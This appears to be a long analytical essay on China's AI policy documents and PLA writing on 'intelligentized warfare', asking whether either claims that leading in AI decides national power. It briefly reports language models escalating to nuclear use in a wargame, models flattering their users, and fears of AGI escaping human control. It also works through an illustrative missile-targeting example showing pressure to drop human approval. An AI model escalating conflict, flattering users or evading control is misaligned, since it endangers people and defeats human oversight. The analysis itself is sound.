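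## What do China's own plans say about leading in AI?

On 20 July 2017, before Putin spoke in Yaroslavl, China's cabinet, the State Council, released a plan to bring the country to a world-leading level in AI by 2030. American fears of losing an AI race to China date from that year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The State Council, and later Xi Jinping, discussed growth, public services and independence from foreign suppliers at length. When they explained why AI matters, they did not claim that its leader would rule others.

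### The 2017 plan

Four specialists on China translated the plan within two weeks, as DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017). The State Council began by calling AI a "strategic technology" and a "new focus of international competition". As evidence, it said the major developed countries were already drawing up AI strategies to raise their competitiveness and protect their security. It concluded that China had to take the initiative. This argument rests on what other governments believed. The State Council did not explain what a country that took the initiative could then do to the others.

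The State Council gave fuller reasons for expecting AI to help the economy. It thought that AI would change how people produce, distribute and consume goods, and that China needed a new source of growth because its economy had entered the "new normal", the official term for slower growth. It thought AI could help with an ageing population and a damaged environment by making public services more precise. It also wanted systems that would detect shifts in the mood of groups early enough for officials to respond, and it considered AI irreplaceable for keeping society stable. None of the three forms of the claim covers this kind of power over China's own citizens.

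The planners admitted that China was behind. It ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents, and they thought it led in speech and image recognition. But it lacked original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and it had far too few leading researchers. They set goals for three dates.

| | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
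| 2025 | World-leading in some areas | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, and "the world's primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The targets for the core AI industry imply growth of roughly 20 per cent a year after 2020. The planners aimed for related industries to be worth ten yuan for every yuan in the core industry by 2030, so even in 2017 they expected most of the money to come from AI's spread into other industries.

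The plan has one short section on defence. The State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment, and wanted civilian laboratories and the armed forces to exchange technology. It expected AI to strengthen national defence but did not argue that the side with better AI wins wars. PLA officers took up that question in their own writing.

### Leading and dominating

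DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), an analysis by the plan's translators, puts the word "lead" in quotation marks. The caution makes sense, because the plan contains several kinds of leading. China and the United States could both have AI at a world-leading level, but only one country can be *the* primary innovation centre. The Chinese could also be read as "a major world centre", because the adjective *zhuyao* can also mean "major" and Chinese has no articles. Even if the plan means "the primary centre", other countries need not lose much, just as people outside New York, the world's largest financial centre, still trade shares and grow rich.

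Other phrases are more competitive. The State Council wanted China to occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology, a position that only some countries can hold. It also wanted a "first-mover advantage", which implies that countries that start later will struggle to catch up. It didn't explain why they would, even though it planned for China to overtake countries that had started earlier.

The plan argues in economic terms that AI's effects will be large, but it only asserts that an early lead would last. Putin said the leader in AI would rule the world, whereas the State Council described what China would gain and did not mention what other countries would lose. A U.S. government that cared strongly about relative gains could still find the plan alarming, because China's share would grow whatever China intended to do with it.

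### Xi's speeches to the Politburo

The Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the Communist Party, holds regular study sessions at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. The sessions also show lower officials what the leaders care about. The session on 31 October 2018 was about AI. The public record of it is a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, translated in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018). Xi may have given reasons that Xinhua left out.

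Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global competition over science and technology. His reason was that AI has a "lead goose" effect, drawing other industries along behind it like the bird at the front of a flock. He came closest to a claim about power when he said that AI was influencing the structure of international politics and economics, but the summary doesn't explain how. Most of the speech was about the economy. He said China had to raise productivity because it was moving from fast growth to what the party calls high-quality growth, and that it needed to keep the core technologies in its own hands.

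This repeats the economic form of the claim and adds a mechanism, in which progress in AI drives progress in other technologies. It supports the view that a country needs AI. Whether the country has to be ahead of others in AI is a separate question, since AI can have this effect wherever it was developed.

In his newsletter on Chinese politics, Bishop (2018) wrote that the party clearly saw AI as the main technology battleground of the future, whose winner would have "massive economic, social and military advantages". That may be a good guess at what party leaders think, but Xinhua's summary mentions no winner and no military use of AI, and it mentions national security only as something to protect from AI's risks.

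The Politburo next held a session on AI on 25 April 2025. The fullest public account again came from Xinhua, as DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* points out. In the translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi spoke of how to "win superiority in the field of AI". "Superiority" is a stronger word than the "initiative" of 2018, and those who think China is racing can fairly cite it. Xi listed what superiority requires, including breakthroughs in basic theory and Chinese-made high-end chips and software, but did not say what it would bring. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so Beijing had a practical reason to make its own whether or not it thought a lead in AI was decisive.

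In the same speech, Xi said that AI could be an "international public good" and promised to help poorer countries build up their technology. This promise seems at odds with the wish for superiority, as Putin's offer to share did. But China can pursue both if it expects to supply the technology, because customers who build on Chinese systems are likely to adopt Chinese standards too.

### AI Plus and the Five-Year Plan

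Xi had also told officials to concentrate on applications, and four months later the government set targets for them. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, covers science, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government and international cooperation. Its targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) are a "penetration rate" above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council did not define penetration alongside these figures, so officials may find it easy to report success.

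AI Plus hardly mentions rivals. The State Council reasoned that AI raises output when farms, factories, clinics and offices use it, and that China can spread it quickly because it has plentiful data, a complete range of industries and many places to try things out. It also asked for better chips and progress on very large computing clusters, but only to support the applications. Of the four conditions for a decisive lead, AI Plus deals with the first, large effects, and with part of the second, turning effects into strength at home. An American who holds the economic form of the claim might still find AI Plus more worrying than any plan to build the best model, because it set quotas for adoption a month after the White House had named slow adoption as the main thing holding the United States back.

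On 12 March 2026 China's legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that it was the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular and since the United States and its partners restricted chip exports. The opening chapter, as translated in the *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* by EUCLERA, a legal-reform project, describes rivalry between major countries as more intense than ever, a shift in the international balance of power, and faster technological breakthroughs. It presents the shift and the breakthroughs side by side, but does not state that technology, let alone AI, will determine the balance of power.

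The plan's chapters on AI call for China to "seize strategic advantages in AI industrial applications". This is again the economic form of the claim, and the aim is to lead in using AI. The reasons come from problems listed at the start of the plan, such as weak demand, pressure on jobs and a changing population. The separate military part gives priority to the PLA's move towards intelligentized warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes.

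Readers have disagreed about the draft plan's tone. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence* counted more than 50 mentions of AI in the draft. Yet Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the government's language "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models on one index. Others noticed confidence. In MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), the researcher Meicen Sun recalled that five years earlier Chinese science officials still thought of themselves as catching up with the United States. The same article quotes the drafters' promise of "extraordinary measures", which covers quantum technology and other fields as well as AI.

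Analysts who follow Chinese policy mostly agree that the plan puts deployment first. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* treats this as a warning to Washington and Brussels, because widely used technology would bring China geopolitical leverage as well as growth. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written before the legislature met, thought that Beijing regarded AI as unlike any other general-purpose technology, and that betting so heavily on it did not guarantee success. These analysts disagree about how well diffusion will work and what it will do for China abroad. A separate dispute, over whether China also wants to be first to AGI, starts from half a sentence in the same plan.

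### Is China racing to AGI?

China's 15th Five-Year Plan includes "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in a list of technologies to encourage, between AI agents and the coordination of large models. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) called this the first mention of AGI in a consequential national policy document, but not everyone thinks the phrase means AGI. Transformer points out that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". In an online discussion, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant replied that the phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017 and cited an article arguing that it did not mean AGI there either.

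The plan's next sentence counts somewhat against the milder reading. It calls for developing general-purpose language models alongside models for particular industries. General-purpose models already exist, so if "general AI" meant only that, there would be little left to explore. The term probably refers to something beyond today's systems. But the plan gives no date, budget or method for it, though it includes many numbers elsewhere.

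In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, wrote that the story of China racing to superintelligence to gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". One of his co-authors set out the evidence in Transformer. AI Plus does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In an article for the party newspaper *People's Daily*, China's top planning agency compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which no country kept to itself. And the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which an American-style state project to build AGI would need.

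Two specialists quoted in the article give reasons for the pattern. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says the party has long asked what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now. Graham Webster, one of the translators of the 2017 plan, says people in the United States tell a heroic story about AGI, in which a single laboratory carries humanity into a new era, and that he doesn't see this in most Chinese discussion.

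Public plans are weak evidence about secret intentions, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". The point about computing power is better evidence, because a project on that scale needs chips, buildings and electricity that would be hard to hide, but it may be going out of date. The Five-Year Plan calls for feasibility studies of very large computing clusters and for stronger nationwide monitoring and scheduling of computing power. It presents the scheduling as a way to match supply with demand. That may be its only purpose, but the scheduling would also make it easier to direct computing power to one project later.

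The best evidence that China is pursuing AGI comes from its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) counts Alibaba among the established firms that explicitly aim at superintelligence, and cites a Bloomberg report that its chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. Transformer counters that these firms spend a fraction of what Western laboratories do. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, since Zhipu is a start-up and Alibaba can fund research from its own very large business.

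Spending also measures only one route to AGI, which is to train ever larger language models on ever more chips. Some prominent Chinese scientists prefer another. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, argue that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Scientists who doubt the American method may still want AGI, and Zhu's institute is named for it. Low spending on chips therefore shows that China is not copying the American approach, but it doesn't show whether China hopes to reach AGI another way.

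Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says Chinese firms spend less because they have fewer advanced chips and less money. She adds that diffusion suits China's strengths, which include strong industry and plenty of data from particular sectors. If she is right, the emphasis on diffusion is partly a response to shortages of chips and money. Beijing might then change its mind if chips became plentiful, or if it came to believe that an American laboratory was close to an intelligence explosion.

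Official statements since 2025 are mixed. Xi's talk of superiority and the half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan suggest growing ambition, and Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. But Qi (2026) reported in *Xi Offers Four Observations on AI Development, Governance* that when Xi addressed the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi put openness and cooperation first, including open-source software, and then awareness of risks. The conference's theme was agents, and much of the discussion in the smaller sessions was about how to govern them, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026). Speeches to foreign guests are a poor guide to what a government will do, but Chinese firms have freely released many models, which makes a lead harder to keep.

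Several Chinese companies want AGI, and the government now probably names it as something to explore. But none of the official texts contains the claim that leading in AGI decides national power, and Beijing has not allocated its chips and money as though it believed that. Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" seems right about the race for lasting dominance, but it would be wrong about Chinese interest in AGI.

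American statements can also weaken the position of people in China who would prefer to go slowly. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at the same Shanghai conference a year earlier, in July 2025, when the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". At one meeting, a Chinese participant said this line made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

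## What is "intelligentized warfare", and does the PLA say that AI decides wars?

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects AI to bring a new kind of war, which it calls "intelligentized warfare" (*zhinenghua zhanzheng*). Some officers and professors argue that the side with better AI will win such a war, which is the military form of the claim that leading in AI decides national power. They write mostly in the army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, and in military journals, where other officers warn that AI makes mistakes, that the PLA has too little data to train it, and that commanders may trust it too much. China's leaders use the term and say that war is changing and the PLA must keep up, but they have not publicly said that the side with better AI will win.

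### Three stages

Chinese planners divide the modernisation of their armed forces into mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, explains these terms. Mechanization means acquiring modern tanks, ships and aircraft to match those of other major powers. Informatization means connecting them so that they can share data. This produces more data than staff officers can read. Intelligentization means using AI to manage that data, speed up decisions and operate some weapons without a crew.

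The stages overlap. According to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET report (Bresnick 2024), Xi Jinping told the PLA in October 2017 to complete basic mechanization and make progress on informatization by 2020, and in the same speech to speed up intelligentization. The PLA therefore turned to AI before it had finished building the networks that AI depends on. Officers were already discussing the idea in January 2016, when Pang Hongliang wrote in *PLA Daily* that an "intelligentisation military revolution" was starting to dawn (cited in Kania 2021).

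The term entered official texts in steps. The government wrote in its July 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". In October 2020 the party's Central Committee called for mechanization, informatization and intelligentization to develop together, and the 14th Five-Year Plan repeated this instruction to the PLA the next year. GeoSecurity Forum's *China's AI Military Integration* (2024) paraphrases Xi as telling the Party Congress in 2022 that the PLA had to grasp the character of informatized and intelligent warfare and develop unmanned, intelligent forces faster.

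The National Defense University, where the PLA trains its most senior commanders, also published a new edition of its textbook *Science of Military Strategy* in 2020. Mayer (2025), in *Codifying intelligentized warfare*, calls this edition a decisive turn in doctrine because it treats intelligentized warfare as the dominant form of future conflict. That may be too strong, since a textbook describes what officers should expect but doesn't order them to fight in a particular way. Bresnick found that by 2024 the PLA had still published no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, and that its definitions of the term were deliberately vague. The American research organisation CNA surveyed 52 articles from party, government and military media, and reported in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) that most of the writers did not explicitly define the term.

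Stokes (2024), in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, that the official reason for intelligentizing is that the PLA must keep pace with changes in the technology of war. Xi also wants a "world-class" military by the middle of the century, and the PLA measures itself against the US military. But an army could reach that standard without the best AI, and the leadership has not said in these texts that the country with the best AI wins.

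### Why AI is supposed to win

PLA authors often discuss *zhisheng jili*, or "winning mechanisms", the reasons one side beats another in a given kind of war. Li Minghai of the National Defense University wrote in *PLA Daily* in January 2019 that AI would be a key "war-winning mechanism". The Washington Times (2019) reported this to American readers eleven days later.

Many PLA writers expect AI to bring victory by speeding up decisions. They describe combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts (the OODA loop). The side that completes the loop first can act while its opponent is still responding to a situation that no longer exists. In 2024 Major General Zeng Haiqing, of the Henan Provincial Military District, wrote that intelligent systems would shorten the loop and make "instant kills" possible.

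Li also wrote about an "algorithm game", which the Jamestown Foundation examined in *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*. If both sides use software to interpret the battlefield and propose moves, the contest is partly between the programs, and the side whose program predicts better has an advantage before anyone fires. The idea owes a good deal to the board game Go, at which AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a report based on Chinese-language sources, found that the match led to high-level PLA seminars and shaped the army's thinking about AI more than any war had. One Chinese commentator compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. But Go, like chess, is a poor model of war. AlphaGo could also practise by playing against itself millions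 of times, while the PLA has no comparable supply of modern wars to learn from.

Zeng described swarms of cheap drones, unmanned vehicles and underwater craft that divide up a task among themselves and attack together. A ship with 50 interceptors, each able to stop one drone, cannot stop 60 drones. AI matters to swarms because few armies have enough people to steer every drone by hand. In January 2026 Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology had tested a system with which one operator could control more than 200 drones. An army also needs factories to make the drones, and China leads the world in making cheap ones. Production might therefore do more to decide such a battle than having the better algorithm.

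Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that PLA writers assume human officers and AI will complement each other in making decisions. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Science and Technology Commission of China's top military body, the Central Military Commission, thought a hybrid of human and machine would be the highest form of future intelligence.

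PLA authors also expect each side to try to deceive the other. Invented signals, maps and videos could mislead an enemy's AI, and forged news could weaken the enemy's will to fight. Deception works against the other mechanisms, because an army that lets software choose its targets has more to lose when someone deceives the software. Zeng and Li, who warned of such deception in 2024, thought AI would "change the nature of the fog of war" without removing it. If they are right, the side with less advanced AI could still counter the leader by feeding it false information.

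Some PLA writers expect combat to reach what they call a "singularity", when it moves too fast for the human mind. Commanders would then supervise machines that act on their own (being "on the loop") instead of approving each action (being "in the loop"). The term refers only to the speed of combat, not to an intelligence explosion. Kania doubted that the PLA agreed about it. She thought the PLA's habit of keeping decisions at the top could have either effect, since generals who distrust their subordinates might welcome a machine or might refuse to give it authority.

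### One strike, worked through

In January 2025, Gao Kai and Chen Liang proposed in *PLA Daily* a way to apply AI to missile strikes. Both are from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan. They called the method "order-dispatch", a term from Chinese ride-hailing apps. In the passage that Wang and colleagues translate, commanders issue a live list of targets instead of deciding beforehand which unit will fire at what. Software works out what each available weapon could do to each target, assigns the tasks and connects the units that will carry them out.

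Suppose a drone spots an enemy missile launcher that will drive away after 15 minutes. The times below are invented to show where the system would help.

| Step | Staff do it by hand | Order-dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the launcher in the drone's video | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Report it to headquarters | 6 minutes | 1 minute |
| Choose a weapon that can reach it | 8 minutes | 1 minute |
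| Commander approves | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Missile flies to the target | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Total | 25 minutes | 10 minutes |

If people do the work by hand, the missile arrives ten minutes after the launcher has gone. With the software, it arrives five minutes before the launcher leaves. But if enemy crews adapt by moving after nine minutes, the strike with software, which takes ten, misses too. The easiest step left to cut is then the commander's approval, which would bring the total down to eight minutes. An army can therefore end up considering whether to let machines kill without permission, even if it doesn't want them to. Writing on the battlefield singularity is concerned with this pressure.

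The software also has to match weapons to targets. Suppose the list has a launcher worth 10 points and a supply truck worth 4, and the available weapons are one missile and one group of drones. The missile has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the launcher and an 80 per cent chance of destroying the truck. The drones have a 30 per cent chance against the launcher and 70 per cent against the truck. Sending the missile to the launcher and the drones to the truck gives an expected 0.9 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 11.8 points. The reverse assignment gives 0.3 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. Any officer could work this out for two targets, but with 200 targets and 300 weapons nobody could do it by hand in time.

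If the launcher is a wooden decoy, the expected gain falls to 2.8 points, and the army has wasted its best missile faster than its staff could have. If the enemy jams the link between the drone and headquarters, the list of targets goes out of date and the software matches weapons to places the enemy has left. The system helps only if the sensors are right and the network survives, and a capable enemy would attack both.

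Wang and colleagues consider existing AI well suited to finding and classifying targets but not to making tactical decisions in ambiguous situations. They were judging the models of late 2025, so this limit may not hold for long. They also point out that PLA writers discuss using AI to shorten the loop only as a concept and report no applications. Gao and Chen proposed a mechanism but gave no evidence that it works.

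### Overtaking on the bend

Most of the PLA's hopes for AI concern catching up with the United States. In 2017 Liu Guozhi used the phrase *wandao chaoche*, or "overtaking on a bend". He warned, "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" The United States had decades of experience with mechanized and networked forces, but if AI changed what makes an army strong, that experience would count for less and China might pull ahead.

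Fear was as important as ambition in this thinking. Kania found that PLA officers remembered missing the earlier revolution in information technology and worried about a new "generational gap" between themselves and the Americans. In August 2025 Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the National University of Defense Technology, instead described intelligentization as a way for China to open such a gap over the armed forces of developed countries. This is one of the clearer claims that AI could give China superiority over them, though what Wang and colleagues quote does not explain why those countries could not close the gap.

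Liu's phrase supports a claim that this is a good moment to invest, but it has the same weakness as the 1983 warning about Japan. If one country can overtake the leader, another may later overtake that country. To show that the winner would stay ahead, Liu would have needed to explain why this is the last chance to overtake.

### Data, trust and untested forces

Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. People at the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of them, and people in the arms industry wrote 16. He picked the 59 for their doubts, so they show what worries these experts but not how common such doubts are. Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead in military AI. Authors at Tsinghua University described China's military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an overstatement.

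They worry a great deal about data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still records some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. China has not fought a war for over four decades, so the PLA has no recent combat data, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of battle. Even a war might not solve the problem, because it is often unclear in combat what a sensor detected, especially when the enemy is trying to mislead it. The people who label the data for training could easily get it wrong. A targeting system trained only on data from exercises could fail in its first real battle, even if it did well in later exercises.

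Many of these writers also distrust the technology itself. They wrote that AI cannot explain its recommendations, that small changes to an image can fool it, and that it cannot tell combatants from civilians. Most of the articles Bresnick cites include fears that such systems could make pre-emptive attacks more likely or a crisis harder to control.

Another group worries about the officers who would use AI. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for things its commanders often cannot do, including judging a situation, making their own operational decisions and handling surprises. Liu Kui, of the Nanjing Army Command College, wrote that the quality of the users determines whether intelligentized operations succeed, because they must ask the right questions and take responsibility for the answers. One *PLA Daily* writer made the same point by comparing AI to a good violin, which still depends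 on the player. Although AI looks like a remedy for commanders' weaknesses, an officer who cannot judge a situation will also find it hard to judge an AI system's assessment of it.

These doubts deserve some weight because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career, as Bresnick points out. For that reason, he also counted recommendations for improvement as admissions of weakness. But an officer who describes a shortage may be asking for money to fix it. Kania expected the services to use intelligentization in their competition for resources, which could encourage them to exaggerate both the promise of AI and the PLA's need for it.

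Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reviewed more than 370 articles from *PLA Daily* and found the same mixture. The writers expected large gains in battlefield awareness, decision-making, unmanned weapons and operations against the enemy's mind. They also acknowledged that AI systems can malfunction, learn from biased data or be manipulated. On this evidence, enthusiasts and sceptics disagree mainly about timing, and few of the sceptics want the PLA to do without AI.

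### Large models and AGI in *PLA Daily*

Since 2025 the discussion has turned to large models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In January 2025, Millennium Post's *AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* reported on an article recommending that commanders make the plan and AI carry it out under their supervision, because AI lacks originality and self-awareness. In March, Hu Jianxin warned *PLA Daily* readers about hallucinations, the false statements that such models present with confidence. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reported another writer's warning that models tend to agree with their users, even endorsing obvious errors. This tendency is particularly dangerous in an army where subordinates may already hesitate to contradict a general.

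The Takshashila Institution's *What's so Intelligent About China's Warfare?* (2026) describes military models that researchers have built on the Chinese company DeepSeek's systems. The models take in several kinds of intelligence and produce assessments and recommendations for commanders. PLA authors also write a good deal about "agents", by which they usually mean drones or other unmanned machines that coordinate with one another, rather than software that carries out office tasks, the more common meaning elsewhere.

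In the most ambitious of these articles, *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (21 January 2025), Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defense University asked whether AGI would end war, become the ultimate deterrent, change the nature of war or overturn its theory. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. Rong and Hu spelled the term out in Chinese and then used the English abbreviation "AGI", so they almost certainly meant human-level AI. The phrase in China's Five-Year Plan is more ambiguous.

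They came close to the AGI form of the claim. Earlier AI improves existing weapons, they wrote, but AGI would have far larger effects because it would speed up scientific progress. They thought it would favour the attacker, and that a weaker side might have no chance to act. They also told readers to guard against an enemy's surprise attack using AGI.

But they did not conclude that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. They thought the technology would spread easily because it is much easier to use than nuclear weapons, and they left open whether small, weak countries would stand a chance. They thought an advantage for the attacker would tempt both sides to strike first and create new security dilemmas. They doubted that people could control a system smarter than themselves, and mentioned an American wargaming study in which language models launched nuclear weapons even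 when they started from a neutral position. Their advice was to "boldly embrace it and maintain caution". In an afterword, the editor Ye Chaoyang wrote that whoever sees the trends in technology clearly will be better placed to seize the initiative. He attributed this advantage to foresight rather than to having AGI, and did not explain further how it would arise.

Few similar articles appear to have followed. The article's English translator, who edited an AI translation, says that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 moved to practical matters such as procurement and the use of DeepSeek. The article offers two professors' reflections, not a plan, but it does show that people who teach China's senior commanders had considered AGI seriously, and that *PLA Daily*, whose editors check articles against the party's positions, was willing to print the professors' fears about losing control.

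This also qualifies a RAND finding. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and reported that PLA authors paid little attention to escalation or to AI that escapes control, but Rong and Hu wrote about both in that period. How worried the PLA seems depends partly on which publications a researcher picks. Bresnick found plenty of concern about escalation in an earlier set of 59 papers, but 12 of them came from civilian universities. Many of RAND's 16 journals are technical, and an author who improves a drone's flight path has little reason to discuss nuclear war.

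### What the PLA has bought and shown

Purchases are a better guide than articles to what an army is doing. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), the CSET researchers Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy found 343 AI-related contracts among more than 66,000 published purchase records from 2020. They estimated that the PLA was spending over $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment, roughly 1 per cent of China's official defence budget. It was buying tools for intelligence analysis, information warfare, maintenance, navigation and target recognition. Secret contracts would add to the total, but the published purchases suggest that the PLA was adding AI to work it already did.

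The uses that the PLA reports most openly are similar. Wang and colleagues found that units in several regions were using AI to manage warehouses, and they found many reports of its use in training. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the PLA displayed unmanned vehicles that it called intelligent. The parade proved that the vehicles exist, but onlookers couldn't tell how much they do without human control. *People's Daily* included the simulations that the organisers had used for rehearsals in its list of the parade's intelligent features.

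Outside assessments of fielded weapons have been cautious. Lee judged in *Overtaking on the Curve?* that the PLA was still far from revolutionary uses of AI. Jacob Stokes, quoted in CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024), said that the PLA had plenty of lethal power but that none of it then appeared to have "meaningful levels of autonomy enabled by AI". Swarm tests reported in 2026 suggest some progress since then, but nobody outside the PLA has published evidence that its AI has shortened a real chain of decisions from detecting a target to striking it.

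American officials have sounded more alarmed. Fox News reported that the Pentagon had warned in an annual report on China that the PLA had heavily integrated AI, and wrote of a possible arms race. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, drew attention to the PLA's work on systems like ChatGPT, The Washington Times (2023) reported. These warnings and the cautious assessments can both be right, since an army can put AI into many of its systems without gaining much fighting power, and only a gain in fighting power would support the claim that AI decides wars.

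### Each side as the other's evidence

Many of the PLA's ideas about AI came from the United States. John Boyd, an American air force colonel, developed the OODA loop. Kania found that PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset Strategy and analysed Deep Green, a DARPA project of the mid-2000s meant to predict how a battle might develop and offer commanders options. DARPA's aim was to "keep the enemy firmly inside our decision cycle", which Chinese writers later described as a way for AI to win wars. PLA writers adopted the American distinction between people in the loop and on the loop, which also appears in a Chinese patent for controlling several drones. They also took over American ideas about combining humans and machines, often without defining them clearly.

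American analysts then read the Chinese articles and told Washington what the PLA believed. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* was among the most influential of these studies. Kania urged the United States to compete harder, and the US Air Force's China institute reposted the study's summary. In the preface, her colleague Paul Scharre placed China's AI plan beside Putin's sentence about the ruler of the world, leaving out the rest of what Putin said. To a reader in Washington, the two rival governments would have seemed to agree, but Putin had given no reason for his claim, and the PLA had taken some of its reasons from the Pentagon.

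Kania was open about where the PLA's ideas came from. Counting them as independent support is a mistake. Suppose an American officer writes that faster decisions win wars, a Chinese officer reads this and agrees, and an American analyst reports that the Chinese expect faster decisions to win wars. Three people have now written it down, but the only argument for it is still the first officer's. The analyst's report is useful evidence of what the PLA may build, which an American commander needs to know whether or not the PLA's theory is correct.

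Warnings also come from the Chinese side. In 2024 Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. In February 2025, after Google loosened its rules on military uses of its AI, a PLA social media account accused the United States of risking "opening Pandora's box". This is a security dilemma. Bresnick said on a Lawfare podcast that Americans worry that China is catching up, while people in China worry that they are still behind and that the gap may be widening.

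PLA authors also cite events, which could provide independent evidence. Wang and colleagues note that the PLA has watched the war in Ukraine closely, though human operators still steer most of the drones there and the drones rarely coordinate. In April 2026 a *PLA Daily* commentator wrote that the American and Israeli campaign against Iran had brought AI-driven warfare to a "turning point", and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster (Liu 2026, *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*). The commentator thought it was the first time an army had used AI throughout the cycle of operations. This is better evidence than a quotation from a foreign general because it concerns an actual war. But Iran, like Iraq in 1991, had much weaker conventional forces than its opponents. The campaign is therefore poor evidence about a war between two countries that both have good AI, which is the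 war the PLA and the Pentagon are preparing for.

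## How did the claim enter US defence policy between 2017 and 2020?

In July 2017, the same month China released its AI plan, two American researchers told the US intelligence agencies that AI could change national security as much as nuclear weapons had. By February 2019 President Trump had ordered the government to maintain American leadership in AI, and the Pentagon had published a strategy for using AI. The researchers had explained how AI could have such an effect and given some evidence, but the officials who followed them mostly just asserted that leadership mattered.

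### A report for the intelligence agencies

Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* for Harvard's Belfer Center at the request of IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research arm. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computing and biotechnology, and concluded that further progress could make AI as transformative as those technologies. They considered military, economic and informational superiority, so their report touches on both the economic and the military forms of the claim.

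They expected AI to put long-range attack by drone within reach of poor states and terrorist groups, and to automate hacking that at the time required skilled people. They also thought rich countries with small populations could become stronger, because machines would replace some soldiers and workers. They based this partly on the speed of recent progress. In 2014 the designer of a leading Go program had guessed that machines would need another ten years to beat the best players, and AlphaGo did so in two years.

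In its coverage of the report, Wired (2017) highlighted the nuclear comparison, robot hackers and photo-realistic fake video. Allen told the magazine that armed forces around the world had "essentially come to the same conclusion" about AI, which is evidence of what they believed rather than of what AI can do.

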